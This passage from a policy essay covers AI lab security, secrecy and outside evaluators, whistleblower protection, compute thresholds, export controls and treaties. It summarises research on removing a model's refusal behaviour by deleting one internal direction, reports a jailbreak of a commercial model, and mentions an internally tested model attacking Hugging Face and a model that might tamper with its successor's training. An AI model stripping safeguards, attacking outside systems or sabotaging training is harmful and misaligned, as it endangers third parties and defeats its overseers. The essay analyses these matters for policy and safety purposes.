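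The employee argued that models at that level were mainly dangerous if used by lone terrorists or small groups of them, who are unlikely to have someone inside a cloud company. That is a reasonable argument for a limited standard, and the critic also thought such a theft unlikely. But most readers would not have guessed how limited the standard was, and the employee promised to push for clearer wording. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

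The complaints about OpenAI concern practice more than wording. In autumn 2026 NDTV carried a Reuters investigation based on five people familiar with the company. They said staff had warned its leaders and board about weak security since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository might once have been too large and complicated for a spy to search, but an AI agent can now search it. Three of the sources said the company hadn't regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the sandboxes in which it tests models.

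OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show the programme is working. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, keeps model weights out of the main store, and now reviews its internal tools regularly. According to one of the sources, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

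The critics are anonymous and some have left the company, so they may have grievances. But outsiders have confirmed part of what they said. In July, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' accounts, and through them reached the main code store. Anthropic had a break-in in October, when a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had read internal discussions of sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records. Neither break-in is known to have exposed model weights, which fits OpenAI's claim that it guards its weights more closely than its code.

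### Who pays for security

Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". A rough calculation shows why a company might think so. Suppose a developer is four months ahead of its rivals, and strict security would slow its work by 10%. It would lose 1.2 months of its lead each year. If weaker security meant a 10% chance each year of a theft that wiped out the whole lead, the expected loss would be 0.4 months a year. A developer that cares only about staying ahead would therefore choose the weaker security.

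That calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else. If criminals steal a model that can write exploits, most of the damage falls on people who have nothing to do with the developer. Security costs the company money and slows it down, but the company gets only part of the benefit, so it will tend to invest too little. This is a reason for governments to contribute. In an essay for IFP, an American think tank, researchers who co-wrote the 2024 RAND report propose a national effort to reach SL5. A first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026.

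These controls also burden staff. At SL3, RAND calls for a security team of at least 5% of the workforce, or 250 people in a company of 5,000, and staff have to wait for that team to review sensitive actions. For the higher levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list limits on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships, a ban on remote work for the most sensitive projects, and even on-site living quarters. Researchers who dislike these conditions can move to a less careful competitor and take what they know with them.

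Access controls also hinder safety research. Many popular tools for studying what happens inside a model need full access to the weights, so using them breaks RAND's rules for SL3. Researchers could use them on an isolated network, but only 50 people would have access to it.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests applying strict rules first to the most dangerous models that companies use internally, including versions without refusals that they keep for testing. Fewer people work with these than with the public models, so the rules would slow down less of the company. They are also among the worst models to lose, because a thief wouldn't have to remove the safeguards.

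## Does secrecy protect safeguards or weaken them?

The controls that keep thieves away from a developer's work also keep away people who might notice that its safeguards are failing. Whether secrecy is still worthwhile depends on what the developer is hiding.

| What stays secret | Who gains | Who can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, and anyone an unguarded copy could harm | Outside researchers whose methods need the weights |
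| Training methods | The developer, whose lead lasts longer | Anyone looking for hidden loyalties or dangerous skills that the developer taught on purpose |
| Safety methods | The developer, if attackers could use the details to get past a filter | Other developers, who might find faults in the method or adopt it |
| The developer's own conduct | Its managers and shareholders | Customers, governments, the public and many of its own staff |

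The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights, because nobody can recall a published copy. It is weakest for a company's conduct, because a criminal gains little from knowing that the company ignored a bad test result, while a customer or a government might act on it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, writes that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The July attack on Hugging Face was an exception because the victim could tell the public about it.

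When California sued OpenAI in November, its attorney general said the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is one side's count in a lawsuit, and outsiders have no way to check it. (A company can fairly reply that a full account of an incident may also reveal how it trains and defends its models.)

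### Who can use what a developer publishes

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) thought openness about safety measures and about an AI's goals was plausibly good. But he thought openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI arrives. In a close race, a developer may be unable to win if it uses any safety method that slows it down.

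Suppose a safety method adds three months to development. A developer with a four-month lead can use it and still finish first, but not if publishing its own code cuts that lead to two months. Anthropic's policy now follows similar reasoning, since the company would no longer pause without a significant lead. A long lead only gives a developer time to be cautious, though, and the developer may use that time for something else.

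Bostrom also pointed out that the answer depends on whose welfare counts. Openness may speed up progress, which matters greatly to people who would otherwise die before benefiting. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations should care less about speed and more about avoiding catastrophe. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) shares Howard's worry about concentrated power, which secrecy about methods makes more likely.

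Openness about goals has fewer drawbacks. After Grok's unapproved remarks about South Africa in May 2025, xAI began publishing the chatbot's system prompts. Readers can now check the prompts for suspicious instructions, but they can't use them to detect a loyalty that someone trained into the weights.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing AI research helps people misuse it more than it helps others prevent misuse. Their answer depends on how easily each side can use the knowledge, whether an adequate defence exists, and whether attackers would have discovered the same thing anyway. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, because the maker can fix the program and send the fix to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers not to assume the same is true of their own findings.

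A 2024 paper by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, supports the warning. They compared the internal computations of 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests, and in each model they found a single pattern that largely controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove the pattern without collecting examples of harmful answers, and hobbyists soon wrote software that automates the process.

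Defenders learned that refusal training is shallow, which should help them design better safeguards, but they couldn't repair the models already in circulation. So for open-weight models, publication probably helped attackers more than defenders at first. It didn't help attackers much, because they could already remove refusals by fine-tuning, and it gave them no way to alter a closed model. Still, safety research can produce findings that help attackers, so Bostrom's favourable view of openness about safety needs exceptions.

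The capability finding concerns what has sped up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives conclusions about the risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

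By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, McCandlish has a fairly good case. The redacted details would mostly help other large developers, some of them less careful, while governments and the public need to know how fast progress is rather than how to reproduce it. But the redactions also limited how much detail METR could give about that speed, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Competitors may also soon discover the same methods, in which case hiding them gains little time. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and readers can't tell whether a given redaction protects the world or the company.

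### When colleagues can't see each other's work

Secrecy inside a company creates a similar conflict. Suppose, using invented figures, that each person who can see a model's training data has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year and a 5% chance of noticing if someone has planted a hidden loyalty. With 100 such people, the chance of a leak is about 1% and the chance that somebody notices is over 99%. With 30 people, the
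chances are 0.3% and 79%, and with ten, they are 0.1% and 40%.

The last cuts therefore weaken detection the most. Going from 100 people to 30 lowers leak risk by 0.7 points and detection by about 20, while going from 30 to 10 lowers leak risk by only 0.2 points and detection by almost 40. The loss of detection may be even larger, because a conspirator senior enough to decide who needs to know can leave out anyone likely to object.

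Dividing knowledge limits what a typical employee can give away, but it can't protect a secret from the people who need it for their work. On the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, General Leslie Groves wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. Most workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know they were helping to make a bomb. But Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British team, worked on the design of the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos, so he needed to know some of the project's most valuable secrets. He gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the bomb in 1945 and did not confess until 1950.

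The secrecy also created a safety problem. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that staff at Oak Ridge were handling uranium in ways that could have started a dangerous chain reaction, because the army hadn't told them what the material could do. Los Alamos refused to take responsibility for the plant's safety unless Feynman could explain the physics to the staff there.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. The Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium before it could use Fuchs's information, and it didn't test a bomb until 1949. A stolen model works as soon as the thief has enough chips, so a leak can do more damage. An AI developer also loses more when fewer people can check the work, because it has to worry that an insider has secretly made the model loyal to himself. Nobody had to worry that Fuchs had done that to the American bomb. Groves also had a wartime government behind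 him, while an AI researcher can resign and join a competitor.

Developers can reduce the conflict by separating permission to inspect from permission to copy. Reviewers could search training records and question a model on a secure system without being able to copy its weights. OpenAI keeps sensitive work in separate stores, which makes theft harder, but fewer colleagues will come across problems by accident, so the company would need to appoint people to look for them.

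### Models the public never sees

Developers often use a model internally before they release it, and some models never leave the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argued that internal use should have its own rules. Outside researchers understand these systems least, and governments know little about how companies use them. The report found that some existing rules could in theory cover internal use, but noted that other experts saw a loophole.

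*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains why the loophole matters. Most legal duties begin when a company releases a model to outsiders, whose complaints give the company a reason to fix problems. Internal models have no outside users to complain, yet they may have different settings and more access to the company's systems than released models, and they help build the next generation of models.

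The attack on Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model shortly before release could not have caught the attack. A badly behaved model could also tamper with its successor's training before any outsider had seen either model.

Companies now disclose more than they did in 2025, some of it through METR. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models, identified by METR, that finished training between July and October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the strongest internal model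 said AI made them about 12 times as productive, but these reports are much weaker evidence than the benchmark scores.

METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey and people judge these things poorly.

METR had access to a private version of the August report and to internal data, and found that the public version understated how much development was speeding up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but says the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold, which even a careful reader of the public report could not have worked out.

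### Checking without publishing

Developers can report to a government in confidence. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state can keep the summaries from competitors. But developers write these summaries themselves, and a summary can hide problems. METR found the problem with Anthropic's public report only because it could see the data behind it. A government that receives only summaries would need the power and the expertise to ask for the underlying data.

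Outside evaluators who work within the company can see more of the evidence. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be accountable for its decisions without publishing information that could help malicious people or competitors.

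Six METR employees now have office space and company computers at Anthropic, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators get less, and those at the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

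OpenAI's programme, which it announced on 16 November, is more restrictive. Apollo Research has six people there for four months, and METR, Transluce and Goodfire have separate assignments. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but other critics made similar complaints. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

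OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Some of its terms are also good. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's announcement that OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would not have an employee's usual access.

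In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit, but less so for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because then it mainly protects the managers.

Access is of limited use without enough time and people. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' results were often wrong or overconfident.

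Both companies also choose their own evaluators, who may soften their findings to keep their access. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models, and its criticism of Anthropic suggests it can resist this pressure. It is less clear whether Goodfire can, because it mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers debug and improve models, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it.

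### Staff who speak out

Employees may know where evaluators should look, but they can risk a lot by speaking out. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the dangers that worried these employees weren't illegal.

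California's 2026 law partly closes this gap. It protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company is breaking no law. But it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, and only if they tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. It may not protect an engineer on another team who finds a hidden loyalty, or a safety researcher who tells an outside evaluator.

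In the European Union, whistleblower protections have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They also cover contractors and former staff, but a person must suspect a breach to be protected.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. The three said their dismissals had discouraged former colleagues from speaking openly.

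Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks, since its staff found the hidden recording device at about the same time. But a company that investigates whether its critics leaked information has an interest in the outcome. Twenty House Democrats later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

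OpenAI's rules for assessors also make it harder for staff to warn them. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a manager could have to reveal the complaint to the company first. Apollo also can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused. A confidential route from staff to evaluators, with legal protection for using it, would let evaluators follow up a warning without making the company's secrets public.

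## Can laws and agreements bind every developer that matters?

A law protects a safeguard only if it binds whoever would otherwise remove that safeguard. Perhaps a dozen companies, most of them American or Chinese, can train a model at or near the frontier today. Other developers will match today's models within months or a few years. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody with a few thousand dollars can alter them. A government can inspect a dozen companies but not everyone who downloads the weights, so most AI laws focus on the companies.

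### Counting operations

Legislators need a test for deciding which developers to regulate. Most have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the model can do. The European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

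Cheaper chips lower the price of each operation, so more developers can afford to train models above a fixed compute threshold. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given ability, so dangerous models can end up below the threshold.

Suppose an ability takes 4 × 10^26 operations and $500 million to develop today, and better algorithms cut the operations by two-thirds each year. A law that applies above 10^26 operations would still cover it after one year, when it takes 1.3 × 10^26, but not after two, when it takes 4.4 × 10^25. After three years it would cost about $19 million, even if chips got no cheaper. The ability would be just as dangerous, but many more developers could afford it and none of them would have to comply with the law.

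GLM-5.3 may already be an example. Z.ai said it trained GLM-5, the first model in the series, on 28.5 trillion tokens, with about 40 billion of the model's weights active for each token. Using the common rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token, that training took about 7 × 10^24 operations. If GLM-5.3 builds on that run, later training would need to have added almost 14 times as many operations to reach the American threshold.

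Legislators could lower the threshold every year, but the law would cover more and more harmless models. The EU has a more flexible option, since the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users. But somebody has to test the model first, and with an open-weight model the results may arrive after the weights are public.

### What the rules require

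| Instrument | Whom it reaches | What it requires | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Any company that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, wherever it is based | Testing, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports, security for the model | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can order a withdrawal or recall |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign | A written safety framework; security against outsiders and insiders | Voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they comply with the Act |
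| California's SB 53 | Most duties apply to developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | A published framework that the company must follow, including how it protects unreleased weights; incident reports, usually within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar companies | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
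| China's generative AI measures | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Security assessments and registration for many services; controls on content | Regulators can suspend the service |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Internal and outside auditors | None |

California's law mostly makes companies keep promises they write themselves. It doesn't set a minimum strength for those promises, and a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. Anthropic could therefore drop its commitment to pause without breaking the law. The fines are also small. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year would earn back a $1 million fine in 26 minutes, whereas the EU could fine the same company $600 million.

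The EU Act is the strongest of these instruments and covers open-weight models that pose systemic risk, but it does little about people who modify them. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals took Anthropic's researchers far less than that, probably under 1%.

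Chinese law regulates refusals by AI models. Under a technical standard for AI services, a model should refuse at least 95% of test questions that it shouldn't answer, many of them about politics. These rules don't cover developers that offer no service to the public in mainland China, and they do little to control what foreigners do with a downloaded model. DeepSeek's own policy on publishing weights therefore deals with a danger that the rules mostly don't address.

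The White House accord is the weakest. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the chief executives who signed it with President Trump in September, from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. The signatories cover five of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index. The other four, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, all publish weights. Trump has encouraged "self-policing", so the companies that have auditors will be those most willing to accept them.

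State laws are also vulnerable in the courts. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Transformer warns that SpaceXAI's arguments against one California law could endanger other AI transparency laws.

### The Frontier Act and its rivals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act on 23 July 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. According to Transformer, the original version would require all of them to report critical safety incidents, larger ones to also follow a published framework and undergo a yearly audit, and the very largest to have an outside verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

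The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The power over internal use is valuable because the attack on Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI was testing internally.

The Frontier Act is not yet law and may change a good deal. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would allow stricter state laws. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse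 and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the new Congress. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill that Trump opposed would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

The argument over state law matters for safeguards because Congress is slow. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects to the bill's three-year block on state rules. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that inconsistent state requirements cost small businesses most. His argument is good for consumer rules in general, but weaker for laws that mainly cover developers with more than $500 million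 in revenue.

Some rival proposals target people whom these laws barely affect. Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill would punish company employees who disable technical safeguards, but it would need an exception for tests of dangerous abilities. Senator Mark Warner wants to ban software meant to bypass AI safety controls. A ban could push American websites to remove tools that strip refusals from models, but their makers could host them elsewhere, and safety researchers use the same methods. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems. No open-weight developer could comply if this requirement covered downloaded copies.

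### One model suspended and another beyond recall

The US government has already suspended a frontier model without any of these powers. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with and without certain safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic staff. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department, and calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

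Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown.

The letter gave no detailed reasons. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way to get past Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, already known flaws, which it said other public models could find without bypassing safeguards. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet stop every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

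Anthropic had a product to defend, and the government may have known more than it shared. But if the company described the evidence accurately, the order was an overreaction. The Commerce Department reviewed its concerns and lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

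That same month Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which refused none of CAISI's exploit-building tasks. Once copies were on private machines around the world, neither the US nor the Chinese government could have withdrawn it, and the European Commission's power to order a recall would have had the same problem. A government could forbid companies to host or use such a model, but that would mostly stop people who obey the law, such as the Hugging Face staff who used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack on their servers.

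So the model with the stronger safeguards was the only one a government could switch off. This gives developers who fear a sudden order a bad incentive to publish their models' weights, which puts the models out of reach. American export rules generally don't apply to public information. In November the Commerce Department also deleted its export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The category belonged to a 2025 rule that the government never enforced.

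### Controlling chips instead

Chips are the only ingredient of a frontier model that nobody can download. The most advanced ones depend on a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so governments can try to control who gets them. The argument for restricting access is that developers with fewer chips lag further behind the frontier, which gives defenders more time and leaves fewer developers able to ignore everyone else's standards. Transformer argues that restricting chips makes more sense than punishing Chinese companies for distillation, since nobody knows how much distillation helps them.

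Enforcement has been poor. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. The New York Times reported that the case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues.

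National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips after the United States restricted sales to China. Companies in China could not lawfully buy those chips, but they could seemingly rent time on them, so Chinese developers didn't necessarily need to smuggle any.

In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule that it said would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence if a data centre will give Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

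At a typical 40% of their maximum speed, 750 H100s perform roughly 10^25 operations in a year. That is far too slow for a company that hopes to lead, but it is more than the estimate above for GLM-5's initial training. It would take 750 chips of the kind Anthropic used about three hours to do the 2,200 chip-hours of work that removed GLM-5.3's refusals. Chip controls can slow frontier training, but they can't stop people from altering a published model.

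The rule may not survive in court either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to tell companies its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service. BIS had also backed a bill to give it that authority, apparently because it thought it needed legislation.

Congress may soon tighten controls on chip exports. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. (Eastland says the sales ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent.) The Chip Security Act would require a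 way to track exported chips, and the Match Act would tighten limits on the machines that make chips. None of the three bills was law yet.

The main objection is that controls push China to build its own chip industry. Transformer concedes this but replies that the timing matters more, since even DeepSeek's founder expected the shortage to last at least three years. The reply is convincing if the most dangerous period comes within those years. If it comes later, the United States will have gained a delay but lost its influence over Chinese developers' chips.

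It is also unclear how much of China's effort the controls caused. Beijing was already subsidising chipmaking before 2022, and in 2025 it discouraged companies from buying some of the weaker chips that Nvidia could still sell them. Selling more chips might therefore do little to slow Chinese chipmaking, but it would certainly help Chinese developers now. American policy has not been a clean test of strict controls either. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, more than Huawei expected to make all year. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the H200, the most advanced chip it could sell there.

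### When competitors agree

Companies could also bind themselves by agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists several ways for them to cooperate, including testing each other's models, sharing reports of near-misses, and jointly promising to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold.

The promise to pause is the riskiest of these under American antitrust law, because competitors who agree to hold back a product look like a cartel. A safety motive may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Companies might persuade a court that an AI pause is different, but few general counsels would want to be the first to try.

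Sharing test methods or warning a rival about a flaw is much easier to defend, but Felstead argues that the possibility of a lawsuit still discourages companies. Until 2024, the two federal antitrust agencies had joint guidelines on when competitors may work together. He suggests new guidance and legal protection for specific kinds of safety work, modelled on existing protections for shared research and information.

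An exemption should be narrow, because a few companies that can lawfully agree to slow down could also use the agreement to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. A government could avoid much of this problem by ordering the pause itself. Either way, a pause by American companies wouldn't bind Moonshot, whose best open model was only 64 days behind in November.

### Governments that don't trust each other

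In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) responds to officials in Washington who often say that strict rules at home would let China win. He argues that a lead gained by dropping safety rules doesn't last, and that an advantage isn't worth giving up safeguards for if it disappears within months. He cites a measured gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

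This is a good argument against dropping rules that cause little delay. It is less persuasive about a long pause, because the same short lag means a country that pauses alone would soon fall behind. Abiri's evidence therefore supports modest rules in each country, but strict rules only if both countries adopt them.

Axios reported that after Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed on a dialogue about advanced AI and a channel for discussing incidents. A warning through that channel about an escaped agent or a stolen model could be very useful. But neither arrangement requires a Chinese or American developer to keep a safeguard.

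A treaty could bind every developer that matters if each side could check that the other was complying. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. It would prohibit nearly every model discussed here, so governments would accept it only if they believed something close to Yudkowsky's argument that such AI will kill everyone.

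In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit describes how inspectors could check whether developers obey limits on training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on. The developer would declare its training runs and keep records of them. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and repeat small parts of the declared training to see whether it produced those snapshots. If 5% of a country's declared chips had taken part in a secret run, checking 60 at random would find at least one of those chips 95% of the time.

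Inspectors can only sample chips they know about, so suspected smuggling like Megaspeed's matters to a treaty as well as to export controls. Tracking devices like those the Chip Security Act calls for would help, but each government would worry that the other could use them for spying. Large data centres are easier to find because they draw as much power as a city and their construction is visible in satellite images.

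Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is probably one reason there aren't more. Its inspectors have physical material to measure, because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough that a bomb can't be ruled out. The factories that produce these materials are large and tend to leave traces that inspectors can detect.

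The treaty has still failed at times. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors learned its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Deterrence may still work with nine nuclear powers, but an agreement on AI would fail even if far fewer than nine developers published dangerous weights.

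Chips resemble uranium fairly well, because few companies can make the best ones and a frontier training run needs thousands of them. Weights are less like uranium, because GLM-5.3's fit on an ordinary hard disk, copying them leaves the original intact, and using them doesn't use them up. A treaty could therefore control what developers train, and perhaps what they publish, but only if it did so before the weights got out. A treaty signed now by the United States and China would not remove the copies of GLM-5.3 that people downloaded in August.

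## If unsafeguarded copies exist, can the harm be contained?

Nobody can recall a published model, but people can still limit the damage it does. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this adaptation, which means reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing who has it. They argue that restrictions on models will work less well as more organisations develop them, because some developers will leave out safeguards and some countries will let them.

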